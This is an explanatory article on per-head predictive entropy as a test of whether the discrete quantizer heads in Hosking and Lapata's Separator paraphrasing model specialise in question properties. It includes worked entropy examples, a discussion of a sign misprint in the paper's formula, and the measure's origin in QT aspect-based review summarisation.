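# Per-head predictive entropy as a test of whether heads specialise in linguistic properties

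## What are the heads, codes and properties in this test?

Per-head predictive entropy is a measure from natural language processing. It gives the uncertainty that remains about a labelled feature of a sentence, such as its question word, after we know the value that a single "head", or part of a neural network, has assigned to the sentence. When little uncertainty remains, the value nearly determines the feature, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the head specialises in it. Hosking and Lapata (2021), in *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing*, applied the measure to Separator, their model for rewording English questions, to find out what its heads represent. Separator stores the form of a question as four whole numbers, one per head, and its training does not specify what any of them should represent.

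The heads in this test are in a bottleneck between the part of Separator that processes a question and the part that generates one. In this field, "head" usually means an attention head, one of the parallel units inside each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). Separator has attention heads too, but the test does not examine them.

### One meaning, several forms

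"How heavy is a moose?", "What is the weight of an average moose?", "How much do moose weigh?" and "Average weight of the moose?" share a meaning but differ in form. Hosking and Lapata print them in the same cluster. A paraphrasing system takes one question from such a cluster and produces another. People use these systems to create extra training data, reword queries and find duplicate questions on forums.

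Hosking and Lapata kept to questions partly because there is a workable test of whether two questions are paraphrases, which is whether they lead to the same answer. Questions also take fewer forms than sentences in general, and more data exists for them. But even in questions, meaning and form are not fully separate. Hosking's doctoral thesis, *Learning Weakly Structured Representations for Text-to-Text Generation* (2024), gives the example "A moose is how heavy?", which a listener could take as surprise at the animal's weight. Hosking and Lapata grant that an arbitrary change of form is likely to change the meaning. They rely on the weaker assumption that one intent can have several phrasings, which they call "local independence".

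Some earlier systems translated a sentence into another language and back, or compressed and reconstructed it, with little control over how much the form changed. Others took the desired form as a second input, such as a parse tree, and depended on someone supplying a suitable one. Separator had to keep the meaning fixed and find a new form by itself.

### The encoder and its attention heads

A transformer encoder splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, so that the vector for "heavy" comes to reflect the "how" before it and the "moose" after it.

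Attention heads move information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) describes heads that each compute a query, a key and a value vector from every token. For each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, scales the results and converts them into weights that add up to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. In the original design, each layer runs eight heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs, applies another projection and passes the result through a small feed-forward network.

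Vaswani and colleagues looked at their models' attention patterns and remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of them apparently related to sentence structure. They gave examples but did not measure this. Their remark is also only about attention heads, so it gives no reason to expect specialisation in the heads that Hosking and Lapata tested.

Separator's encoder is an ordinary one of this type. Hosking lists five layers with eight attention heads each, and 768 numbers per token.

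### From a question to four codes

The encoder outputs one vector per token, so a long question yields more numbers than a short one. Separator brings this down to a fixed size by multi-head pooling. Each token's vector divides into eight slices of 96 numbers. For the slices in position $h$ the model has a learned vector $k_h$, and the dot product of $k_h$ with a token's slice is that token's score. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights. The weighted average of the slices, after a learned linear map $V_h$, is the pooled vector:

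$$\tilde{e}_h = \sum_t \alpha_{h,t} V_h e_{h,t}, \qquad \alpha_{h,t} = \frac{\exp(k_h^\top e_{h,t})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(k_h^\top e_{h,t'})}$$

Here $e_{h,t}$ is slice $h$ of token $t$. The outcome is eight pooled vectors for the whole question, however long it is.

Six of the eight heads form a semantic group and the other two form a syntactic group. The assignment is arbitrary, since no head is better suited to either role before training. Any difference between the groups comes from the training scheme.

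The semantic group stays continuous. Separator uses it to compute the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, then draws the meaning vector from that distribution. A training penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Hosking and Lapata reasoned that the space of possible intents is extremely large, so a continuous space is a fair approximation, whereas surface forms are discrete and fewer.

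For form they used vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu built into an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). The method replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a list of learned vectors. The list is the codebook, and the number of an entry is its code. Separator divides the syntactic encoding among four quantizer heads, each with its own codebook of 256 vectors. If $s_h$ is the part that belongs to quantizer head $h$ and $C_h(k)$ is entry $k$ of that head's codebook, the code is

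$$q_h = \operatorname*{argmin}_{k} \lVert s_h - C_h(k) \rVert$$

If the first part of the encoder's output for "How heavy is a moose?" is nearest to entry 17 of the first codebook, its code is 17, and the rest of the model receives entry 17 in place of the original numbers. The first head's output is then the same for this question as for any other whose first part is nearest to entry 17. A code therefore acts as a cluster label. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the goal of training a codebook as having each vector summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. The numbering is arbitrary, so code 17 need not resemble code 18, and code 17 in one head is unrelated to code 17 in another.

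Networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the error, but the lookup's jump to the nearest entry has no useful gradient. van den Oord and colleagues therefore copied the gradient from the lookup's output straight to its input, as if the lookup had not replaced the vector. They also added a term to the error that pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen entry. Hosking and Lapata kept both methods and updated the codebooks by moving averages, so that each entry moves gradually towards the vectors assigned to it. The lookup involves no chance, so after training the same question always receives the same four codes, and the heads can be studied by sorting questions and counting.

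van den Oord and colleagues thought discrete codes a natural fit for language, which is itself discrete, and one of their experiments bears on what Separator's codes might come to hold. They trained a model on recordings of 109 speakers with no linguistic supervision. When the model reconstructed an utterance from its codes, the words stayed the same and the intonation changed. Codes can thus line up with linguistic content that nobody has labelled, although this says little about what any one code will hold. The method has since spread well beyond that setting. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) names the speech system Fish-Speech and the multimodal model Janus-Pro among its users.

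After the lookup, Separator joins the four chosen codebook vectors into a single syntactic encoding. The decoder, a second transformer stack of five layers, attends to this encoding and the meaning vector, and generates a question token by token.

### Quantizer heads are not attention heads

An attention head outputs a continuous vector for every token of a question, whereas a quantizer head outputs one of 256 codes for the whole question. Separator has 40 attention heads across its encoder's five layers and four quantizer heads in its bottleneck. Hosking and Lapata state in a footnote that the number and size of the quantizer heads need not match those of the transformer heads.

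Quantizer heads and attention heads are easy to confuse because the paper uses the letter $h$ for both and speaks of assigning "transformer heads" to the semantic and syntactic groups. The model actually assigns slices of the encoder's final output to these groups. Every layer mixes the outputs of its attention heads before passing them on, so the third slice of the final output is not the output of the third attention head. The counts also differ here. Two pooled vectors, with 192 numbers in total, feed four quantizer heads, so each head receives 48 numbers if the division is even. A result about quantizer head 2 therefore describes one such fragment of a sentence summary and cannot be transferred to any attention head.

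### How training puts form into the codes

Hosking and Lapata trained Separator on triples of questions. The first is the target that the decoder must produce, such as "How heavy is a moose?". The second is a paraphrase with a different form, "What is the weight of an average moose?", from which the model takes the meaning vector. The third is an exemplar, a question with the same form as the target but an unrelated meaning, "How much is a surgeon's income?". The model takes the four codes from the exemplar. To reproduce the target, it therefore has to encode meaning in the vector and form in the codes.

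Exemplars of this kind do not exist ready-made, so Hosking and Lapata found them automatically. They ran a chunker, a program that marks short phrases and labels them by type, over the target. Function words such as "how", "is" and "in" stayed as they were, and the label of each remaining phrase took the phrase's place. The result is a template:

| Step | Moose | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How heavy is a moose? | What country do parrots live in |
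| Template | How ADVP is a NP? | What NP do NP VP in? |
| Exemplar | How much is a surgeon's income? | What religion do Portuguese believe in? |

ADVP, NP and VP stand for adverb, noun and verb phrase. Hosking and Lapata chose each exemplar at random from the other training questions with the same template. Where there were none, they made an exemplar by replacing each phrase with a random one of the same type. They also tried part-of-speech tags and truncated parse trees as templates. Chunks with the function words left in were the best compromise, because they were specific enough that the model had to use them and general enough that many questions shared the same template.

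Question words and prepositions are function words, so the template keeps them as written, such as "How" in the first example and "What" and "in" in the second. The exemplar therefore always has the target's question word, and the decoder benefits from reading it from the codes. This means that the four codes *together* carrying the question word is largely a result of the design. Length can still differ between target and exemplar, because a template fixes the number of phrases but not the number of words in each. For example, "How heavy is a moose?" has five words and its exemplar has six.

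The training objective does not specify how the four heads divide the work. It adds up the error in the decoder's words, the term that ties the encoder's output to the codebook entries, and the penalty on the meaning distribution. None of these terms rewards one head for handling the question word and another for handling the preposition.

In early experiments, templates that occurred within the same paraphrase cluster did not end up near each other in the syntactic space. Hosking and Lapata therefore introduced "template dropout", which replaced the exemplar, with probability 0.3, with a question from the target's own cluster that had a different template. Because this question shares the target's meaning, training could in principle lead the syntactic channel to encode some meaning as well.

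### Why the form had to be discrete

Exemplars are available in training, where the target is known. A user who types in a question supplies no exemplar, so the model must find a form on its own. Some forms won't fit the question. For example, no natural question about where parrots live has the form "How ADVP is a NP?".

Hosking and Lapata found that the valid forms for a given question do not lie together in one region of the syntactic space, so slightly changing a continuous form vector may well produce an unusable form. Discrete codes let Separator choose a form by classification instead. A small network takes the meaning and form encodings of the input question and outputs, for each of the four heads, a probability for each code. Hosking and Lapata trained this network on the codes of all the questions in a paraphrase cluster, as examples of forms that suit the meaning. When generating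 a paraphrase, Separator uses the most probable code for each head.

Hosking shows in *tomhosking/separator*, the public code for the model, that the most probable form can be the input question's own form. Given "What do soccer players earn?", the released model returned the same question. Given "What is the income for a soccer player?", it only replaced "income" with "salary". The 2021 paper gives a rewording of the second question that changes more, "How much is a soccer players' salary?".

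Four codes with 256 options each allow $256^4$ combinations, about 4.3 billion, far too many to treat as separate classes. Hosking and Lapata therefore had the network predict each head's code independently of the other three. They justified the small codebooks by arguing that if each head captures one property of a template, each property has few variants, and combining these variants gives the large number of possible templates. When they designed the model, they assumed both that the codes were independent and that each head captured a different property, and they used the entropy test to check these assumptions.

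### The questions: Paralex and Quora

The moose and parrot clusters come from Paralex, a dataset released by Fader, Zettlemoyer and Etzioni. It takes its name from the question-answering system they introduced in *Paraphrase-Driven Learning for Open Question Answering* (2013). The data come from WikiAnswers, a site where users could tag two questions as alternate wordings of each other. This yielded 18 million pairs over 2.4 million distinct questions. The tags are noisy, and when Fader and colleagues checked 100 random pairs by hand, only 55% were true paraphrases. Most of the rest were merely related, like "How big is the biggest mall?" and "Most expensive mall in the world?".

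Hosking and Lapata removed questions that a language detector marked as non-English and spellchecked the rest. Neither step corrects mistaken pairings, so some training examples labelled as having the same meaning probably did not. They then split the clusters 80/10/10 into training, development and test sets. The training set has 1,450,759 questions in 222,223 clusters, about 6.5 per cluster, and the test set has 182,818 questions in 27,778 clusters.

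Their second dataset, Quora Question Pairs, comes from the question-and-answer site Quora. Ansari and Sharma (2024) give its size as 404,290 pairs in *First Quora Dataset Release*. The labels mark whether two questions have the same meaning, so that developers can build systems that direct users to existing answers. The Center for Data Innovation's example of a matching pair is "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer wording of the same question. Hosking and Lapata's training portion has 138,965 questions in 55,611 clusters, or about two and a half wordings per cluster.

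The differences between the two datasets affect any count of question words. Paralex questions are mostly factual and average 8.2 tokens. Quora questions are longer, averaging 9.7 tokens, and more subjective, and a much higher share of them are "why" questions.

### Properties and uncertainty

In this test, a property is a feature of a question that one can label without looking inside the model. Hosking defines four: the wh-word ("who", "what", "when" and so on, including "how"), fronting (whether the question word comes first, as in "what does a moose eat?", or late, as in "a moose eats what?"), the length in words, and whether the question contains a prepositional phrase. Hosking calls the list "clearly not an exhaustive set", and a head that scores badly on all four may still encode a property that isn't on it.

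Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty about a property. If its possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has zero. Four equally likely question words would have 2 bits. If we use natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has 0.69 nats. A head's predictive entropy is an average of these entropies, one for each code the head can assign.

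A probe is any method of predicting a property from a model's internal representation. Researchers often train a small classifier to do this, but with codes the probe can be a table of counts, which has no parameters to train. To build the table, one groups the questions by the code that a head gave them and counts how many in each group begin with "what", how many with "how", and so on.

A head is specialised if it carries much information about one property and little about others. A whole representation is disentangled if separate parts carry separate properties and each property is in only one part. Heads can specialise without the representation being disentangled. For example, if two of Separator's heads both encoded only the wh-word, each would be specialised, but the wh-word would be in two parts, and changing it cleanly would mean changing both codes.

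## How is a head's predictive entropy calculated?

To score one head on one property, Hosking and Lapata group a set of questions by the code that the head assigns them, measure how mixed the property's values are within each code, and average over the codes. Four heads and four properties give 16 scores. The decoder doesn't affect these scores, because the encoder and the codebooks determine a question's codes before the decoder generates any words. A score therefore reflects how much a head's codes reveal about the input question, not whether they affect the output question.

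### Counting questions by code

The first step, equation 10 in the paper, turns counts into shares. Let $q_h(x)$ be the code that head $h$ gives to question $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the question's value for some property, such as "how" for the wh-word. Among the questions with code $k$, the share with value $a$ is

$$P(a \mid h, k) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(q_h(x) = k)\, I(f(x) = a)}{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(q_h(x) = k)}$$

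The indicator function $I$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the questions with code $k$, and the numerator counts those that also have value $a$. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of questions, but the paper does not specify which part of the data it covers. If a head spread the Paralex test set evenly over its 256 codes, each code would have about 714 questions.

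A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take 100 questions, of which 60 have "what" as their question word, 30 have "how" and 10 have "who". Two heads, A and B, each sort them into three codes:

| Head and code | what | how | who | Questions | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, code 1 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 0.469 |
| A, code 2 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 | 0.722 |
| A, code 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
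| B, code 1 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 1.295 |
| B, code 2 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 | 1.295 |
| B, code 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 1.295 |
| All questions | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1.295 |

The last column gives the entropy of the shares in each row. For code 1 of head A, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is $-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits. A value that never occurs with a code adds nothing to the entropy, because $0 \log 0$ is taken to be zero. Code 3 occurs only with "who" questions, so it leaves no uncertainty and its entropy is zero.

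Head B's codes differ in size, but each has the same 6:3:1 mix of question words as the whole set. Each row therefore has the same entropy as the whole set, 1.295 bits, which is the base-rate entropy. With or without head B's code, the best guess is always "what", which is right for 60 questions. With head A's code, the best guesses are "what" for code 1, "how" for code 2 and "who" for code 3, which together are right for 88 questions.

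Entropy depends on how often each value occurs in a code, whereas the number of correct guesses, a simpler score, depends only on the most common value. For example, a code with six "what" and four "how" questions and a code with six "what", two "how" and two "who" both allow six correct guesses in ten. Their entropies are 0.971 and 1.371 bits; the second is higher because the other four questions are split between two values. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) makes a similar case for using entropy to judge how well an algorithm has clustered labelled data. It shows two clusterings that score the same on a measure based only on the best-matching cluster for each label. On an entropy-based measure they score 0.14 and 0.39, with the higher score for the clustering with cleaner groups.

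### The printed formula and its misprint

Equation 11 averages the entropies of a head's codes to give one number. In the paper it reads

$$\mathcal{H}_h = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \sum_{a} P(a \mid h, k) \log P(a \mid h, k)$$

The printed formula is missing a minus sign in front. The logarithm of a share is never positive, so the formula gives head A a score of −0.397 and head B −1.295. Hosking and Lapata treat a lower score as a sign of higher predictive power, so anyone who used the formula as printed would prefer head B, whose codes reveal nothing about the question word.

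The missing minus sign is almost certainly a mistake in the written formula and not in the computation. In Hosking's thesis, the colour scale for the 16 scores is positive, with marks from 0.4 to 1.4. Hosking and Lapata adapted their formula from *Extractive Opinion Summarization in Quantized Transformer Spaces* (Angelidis, Amplayo and colleagues, 2020), where it has the minus sign and averages only over the codes that belong to the head. The thesis reprints both of the 2021 equations, and the sign is still missing.

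The factor $1/K$ is a less obvious problem. $K$ is the number of entries in a head's codebook, 256 in Separator, whether or not the head ever uses them all. For a code that no question received, equation 10 is zero divided by zero, so the code has no shares and no entropy to put into the average. Whoever runs the test has to leave such codes out and divide by the number that remain, or else count them as zeros, which lowers the score. The paper and the thesis do not specify which Hosking and Lapata did. A corrected version that leaves them out is

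$$\mathcal{H}_h = -\frac{1}{|U_h|} \sum_{k \in U_h} \sum_{a} P(a \mid h, k) \log P(a \mid h, k)$$

where $U_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ gives to at least one question.

Neither text gives the base of the logarithm. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which head scores lowest, but it does affect how to interpret a single score. The 1.4 at the top of the scale would be 1.4 bits if Hosking and Lapata used base 2, but about 2.0 bits if they used natural logarithms.

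### Plain and weighted means

For head A, the plain mean of the three code entropies, as described by equation 11, is $(0.469 + 0.722 + 0)/3 = 0.397$ bits. This mean gives the 10 questions of code 3 as much influence as the 60 questions of code 1.

We can instead weight each code's entropy by the code's share of the questions. For head A that gives $0.6 \times 0.469 + 0.3 \times 0.722 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.498$ bits. The plain mean is the expected uncertainty for a code picked at random, while the weighted mean is the expected uncertainty for the code of a question picked at random. The two means are equal when all of a head's codes have the same entropy, as for head B (1.295 bits), or when the head uses all its codes equally often.

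Now suppose head A split its ten "who" questions evenly between two codes. Someone guessing question words would still be right 88 times, and the weighted mean would stay at 0.498. But the plain mean would fall to 0.298, because two of the four codes would have zero entropy, instead of one of three. So the plain mean depends partly on how finely a head divides its questions, even when the extra divisions reveal nothing new about the property.

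### Conditional entropy and mutual information

The weighted mean is a standard quantity in information theory, the conditional entropy of the property given the code. If $n_k$ of the $N$ questions have code $k$, and $n_{k,a}$ of those have value $a$, it is

$$H(F \mid Q_h) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \left( -\sum_a \frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k} \log_2 \frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k} \right) = -\sum_{k,a} \frac{n_{k,a}}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k}$$

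$F$ is the property's value and $Q_h$ is the head's code, both for a question drawn at random. In the middle expression, the bracket is the entropy of one code, and the factor before it is the code's weight. On the right, $n_k$ has cancelled, leaving a sum over the cells of the count table. Rosenberg and Hirschberg compute the same sum from a table of clusters and labels. Here, each cluster is the set of questions that share a code, and the labels are the question words.

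Subtracting the conditional entropy from the base-rate entropy gives the mutual information between property and code:

$$I(F; Q_h) = H(F) - H(F \mid Q_h)$$

For head A this is $1.295 - 0.498 = 0.797$ bits, and for head B it is zero. The 0.797 is an average over the questions. Knowing that a question has code 3 removes all 1.295 bits of uncertainty about its question word, while code 1 removes 0.826 bits and code 2 removes 0.574.

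All four heads of Separator sort the same questions, so the base-rate entropy of a property is the same for each head. The head with the lowest conditional entropy for a property therefore has the most mutual information about it. This justifies reading low entropy as high predictive power, but strictly only for the weighted mean, because the plain mean can rank two heads differently.

Mutual information between the code and the question word is the same in both directions, but conditional entropy depends on which of the two is given. In *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) applied the same kind of count to Mimi, which compresses speech into discrete codes that each cover 80 milliseconds. They labelled each code in recordings of 58 speakers reading the same sentence with the phoneme (speech sound) that took up most of its 80 milliseconds.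 Given a code from Mimi's first codebook, the average entropy of the phoneme was only 0.31 bits, whereas the entropy of the code given the phoneme was 2.58 bits. An entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to $2^H$ equally likely options, so 2.58 bits is equivalent to about six equally likely codes per phoneme.

A quantizer head in Separator could likewise use six different codes for "what" questions, perhaps because each also reflects some other feature of the question, and still have a predictive entropy of zero for the wh-word. Rosenberg and Hirschberg distinguish homogeneity (each cluster has only one label) from completeness (each label is in only one cluster). Predictive entropy measures only homogeneity. A head can therefore get a perfect score even if it spreads "what" questions over several codes, rather than having one "what" code that could be switched to a "how" code.

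### The range of the measure

Predictive entropy is zero when each code occurs with only one value of the property. A code's entropy is highest, at $\log m$, when its questions are spread evenly over all $m$ possible values. This maximum is 1.585 bits for three question words and 1 bit for fronting, which has only two values. A score of 1 bit would therefore mean that a head gives no information about fronting, but for the question words in the example it would mean that the head has removed about a quarter of the uncertainty.

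This ceiling doesn't depend on the number of codes. Saloev and colleagues compare their 0.31 bits with a "theoretical maximum of 11 bits", the logarithm of the 2,048 codes in Mimi's first codebook. That is the maximum uncertainty about the code. Their data contain about 25 phonemes, so the uncertainty about the phoneme can't exceed about 4.6 bits. Their score is low against either maximum, but a score of 4 bits would look good against 11 bits even though it is close to the correct maximum of 4.6.

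The weighted mean can't exceed the base-rate entropy, which is a lower limit than $\log m$. It reaches this limit when every code repeats the overall mix, as with head B. A single code can have higher entropy than the base rate, but the average over questions can't. The plain mean can. Suppose one code has 54 "what", 24 "how" and 4 "who" questions, and two small codes each have three of each type, so the totals are still 60, 30 and 10. The weighted mean is 1.210 bits, just under the base rate, but the plain mean is 1.433. Subtracting the plain mean from the base-rate entropy would give a meaningless −0.137 bits of "information".

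Because the ceilings differ between properties, many researchers divide by the base rate. In work on HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled speech, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, used phone-normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a speech sound that disappears once the cluster is known:

$$\frac{I(F; Q)}{H(F)} = 1 - \frac{H(F \mid Q)}{H(F)}$$

Rosenberg and Hirschberg's homogeneity score is the same ratio. It is 0 for a head whose codes give no information about the property and 1 for a head whose codes determine it. Head A scores $0.797 / 1.295$, or 0.62. Hosking and Lapata plotted the entropies without dividing them, so their scores are easier to compare between heads for one property than between properties for one head.

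The ratio can also show which average someone used. Saloev and colleagues give a normalised mutual information of 0.84 for the same sentence, so 16% of the uncertainty about the phoneme remained. If their 0.31 bits were the weighted mean, the base-rate entropy would have to be 0.31/0.16, or about 1.9 bits. Four equally common phonemes would give about that much, but the data have around 25. Their 0.31 is therefore probably a plain mean over codes, and the weighted mean would be higher.

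### Why the count table works as a probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which the weighted count gives for a code. A trained probe can only approximate it. The representations they studied are continuous vectors, and the same vector almost never occurs twice, so mutual information can't be calculated by counting. The probe has to generalise from vectors it has seen to others nearby.

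Any error the probe makes in doing so adds to the score. A probe outputs a probability for each value of the property, and its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct value. Pimentel and colleagues write this as the true conditional entropy plus an error term:

$$H_\theta(F \mid R) = H(F \mid R) + \text{average KL divergence of the probe from the truth}$$

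$R$ is the representation, and $\theta$ stands for the probe's trained parameters. The KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the probe's probabilities are wrong, and it is never negative. A trained probe therefore overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates the information in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they do not learn the task themselves.

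The dispute hardly arises for quantizer heads. A predictor that sees only the code can only assign a set of probabilities to each code, and the best probabilities for the questions in the table are the shares themselves. Suppose a trained probe assigned code 1 of head A probabilities of 0.8 for "what" and 0.2 for "how". Its cross-entropy for those 60 questions would be 0.522 bits. With the true shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of the code. Counting gives this entropy exactly for the questions in the table and requires no training that could go badly. How well the shares would predict the question words of new questions depends on how many questions were counted for each code.

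Pimentel and colleagues also proved a result that casts doubt on probing continuous vectors in this way. If a network gives every sentence a different vector, which is nearly always true, its vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentences themselves, so measuring that information reveals nothing about the network. This objection does not apply to Separator's codes, because a great many questions share each one. A choice among 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, far too little to identify a question, so the quantizer has to discard most of what the encoder passed to it. The entropy of the wh-word given the code measures how much uncertainty about that word remains after this loss.

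## Where did the measure come from, and did it pick out a useful head?

Hosking and Lapata took the measure from QT (Quantized Transformer), a system that summarises hotel reviews. Angelidis, Amplayo and colleagues introduced QT in *Extractive Opinion Summarization in Quantized Transformer Spaces* and called the measure "aspect entropy". An aspect is a topic that reviewers discuss, such as food, rooms or service. QT encodes each review sentence with eight heads, and summarising one aspect requires finding the head that best sorts sentences by aspect. QT's developers wanted to find this head without training on sentences labelled by aspect, so they chose it by its entropy.

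### How QT summarises reviews

A single hotel can have hundreds or thousands of reviews, but there are few human-written summaries that a model could learn from. QT therefore learns from the reviews alone, by compressing and reconstructing individual sentences. It summarises the reviews by copying sentences from them, and these sentences should represent opinions that many reviewers share.

QT's encoder puts a special token at the start of each sentence and keeps only that token's final vector of 320 numbers. It splits the vector into eight pieces of 40 numbers, and the same learned transformation expands each piece to 320 numbers. Angelidis and colleagues call the eight resulting vectors "sentence heads" and distinguish them from the encoder's internal attention heads. The sentence heads correspond to Separator's quantizer heads.

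The eight sentence heads share one codebook of 1,024 vectors. During training, QT draws 30 codes for each head, with nearer codes more likely, and passes the average of their vectors to the decoder. When it summarises, it gives each head the single nearest code, as Separator does.

Similar sentences tend to receive the same code, so the number of sentences with a code shows how common an opinion is. If many reviewers write some version of "Excellent location", one code becomes popular. For a general summary, QT draws 300 codes at random, favouring popular ones, then draws 30 sentences near each one. The summary consists of the sentences drawn most often, excluding near-duplicates.

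A summary built this way mixes aspects, and a reader may care about only one. *Opinion Summarization with Quantized Transformers*, the code and data page from Angelidis, Amplayo and colleagues, gives human-written summaries of a Seattle hotel as an example. The general summary covers the staff, cleanliness, rooms, restaurant and location. The food summary adds details such as coffee from 5 a.m. and a free evening wine tasting.

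### Choosing a head with thirty keywords

To summarise only the food, QT has to draw from codes whose sentences are about food, and not every head will have them. Angelidis and colleagues hypothesised that each head encodes a different attribute that the decoder needs to rebuild the sentence. In their illustration, one head captures aspect, another sentiment, and another structure, such as length or punctuation. A code from the sentiment head would group praise for the breakfast with praise for the receptionist, so it would not help to summarise the food.

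Two results suggest that the heads differ. Any head could have used any of the 1,024 codes, but in the trained model no two heads used the same code. In a two-dimensional plot, the codebook vectors also formed eight separate groups. So the heads use different regions of the space, but two heads could still encode the same attribute.

To find the aspect head, they chose five keywords for each of six aspects: building, cleanliness, food, location, rooms and service. Hosking gives "staff" and "concierge" as examples of keywords for service. They then ran a held-out set of review sentences through QT and counted the keywords in the sentences assigned to each code. For code $k$, the share of aspect $a$ is

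$$P_k(a) = \frac{\text{occurrences of keywords for } a \text{ in sentences with code } k}{\text{occurrences of all keywords in sentences with code } k}$$

QT's developers then calculated the entropy of these shares. Suppose the sentences assigned a particular code contain 50 keywords, of which 40 are for food, five for rooms and five for service. The entropy is 0.92 bits. If the keywords were spread evenly over all six aspects, it would be 2.58 bits, the maximum.

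Each head's score is the unweighted mean over the codes it uses, and the head with the lowest score becomes the aspect head. QT then labels each of that head's codes with the aspect that has the largest share, so the code in the example would be a food code. To summarise the food, QT repeats the sampling procedure with only the food codes. QT uses the keywords both to choose the head and to label its codes, and needs no further training for either.

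Thirty words are little supervision, and an earlier system by Angelidis and Lapata had used 30 for each aspect. But the count misses a lot. A sentence about an uncomfortable mattress is not counted if "mattress" is not on the list. The method also counts a sentence twice if it contains two food keywords.

### Summaries from each head in turn

Angelidis and colleagues needed human-written aspect summaries to test whether the chosen head was the right one. No dataset had any, so they created SPACE from TripAdvisor reviews. It has about 1.1 million reviews for training and 50 hotels with 100 reviews each for evaluation. Five people read each review and marked the informative sentences. Sentences with at least four votes were generally kept, a median of 83 per hotel. A classifier sorted these by aspect, and annotators summarised each aspect in up to 75 words. Each hotel has three general summaries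 and three for each of the six aspects, for a total of 1,050. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) uses SPACE and the same six aspects to evaluate summarisers built on GPT-4o.

Angelidis and colleagues produced aspect summaries from each of QT's eight heads and scored them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the human-written ones. They plotted these scores against the heads' mean aspect entropies. One head had much lower entropy than the others and gave better summaries. Its codes for different aspects were reasonably well separated.

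This is the most direct evidence that the measure can pick out a useful head, because only the head changes between the summaries. People wrote the reference summaries, so the standard of comparison is also independent of the keywords. But some link between entropy and ROUGE was to be expected, because the same keyword counts determined both a head's entropy and the aspect labels of its codes. A code with evenly mixed keywords has no clear label, so a high-entropy head was bound to score poorly. The test also has only eight points, all from one trained model, and one point is far from the rest. The result supports choosing the head that stands out, but it is weak evidence that small differences in entropy matter.

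### Other systems and the user study

No other unsupervised system produced aspect summaries, so Angelidis and colleagues built their own systems for comparison. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each review sentence into a vector, grouped the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm, and labelled each cluster using QT's keywords. They then gave the sentences for each aspect to three general summarisers. LexRank selects sentences that resemble many others, while MeanSum and Copycat write new text.

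They also ran a user study in which three people read each summary and judged whether it discussed the given aspect exclusively, partially or not at all. The table shows the results with the average ROUGE-1 scores:

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Exclusively | Partially | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT, aspect | 28.95 | 58.7% | 32.7% | 8.7% |
| LexRank, aspect | 27.72 | 48.2% | 28.0% | 23.8% |
| MeanSum, aspect | 23.24 | 21.8% | 37.3% | 40.9% |
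| Copycat, aspect | 24.95 | 6.7% | 45.3% | 48.0% |
| QT, general | – | 1.1% | 72.0% | 26.9% |

QT's lead over LexRank in ROUGE-1 is small and not statistically significant. LexRank's sentences came from clusters of BERT vectors, with no heads to choose from, so the selected head was about as useful as a standard clustering method when measured by word overlap. Both scored far below the human score of 44.86, which comes from comparing the annotators' summaries with each other. The judges saw a larger difference between the two systems, finding that significantly more of QT's summaries kept exclusively to the aspect. They found that 8.7% of QT's summaries missed the aspect altogether, compared with 23.8% of LexRank's.

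QT's general summaries came from the same trained model but used the codes of all eight heads. Almost none kept to one aspect, as expected of summaries meant to cover everything. Comparing them with the aspect summaries shows that restricting QT to certain codes changes what it selects. It does not show that entropy identified the best head, because the judges saw no aspect summaries from the other seven. The only evidence on that is the ROUGE comparison between heads.

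### Later summarisers did not choose a head

Good aspect summaries turned out not to require choosing a head. *Unsupervised Extractive Opinion Summarization Using Sparse Coding* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Zhao and Chaturvedi, 2022) kept QT's eight-head sentence encoding but used all the heads. Its system, SemAE, represents each head's vector as a mixture of 1,024 learned vectors instead of a single code. For a summary of a hotel's food, SemAE averages the representations of sentences that contain food keywords, then selects sentences that are close to this average and unlike the hotel's reviews as a whole.

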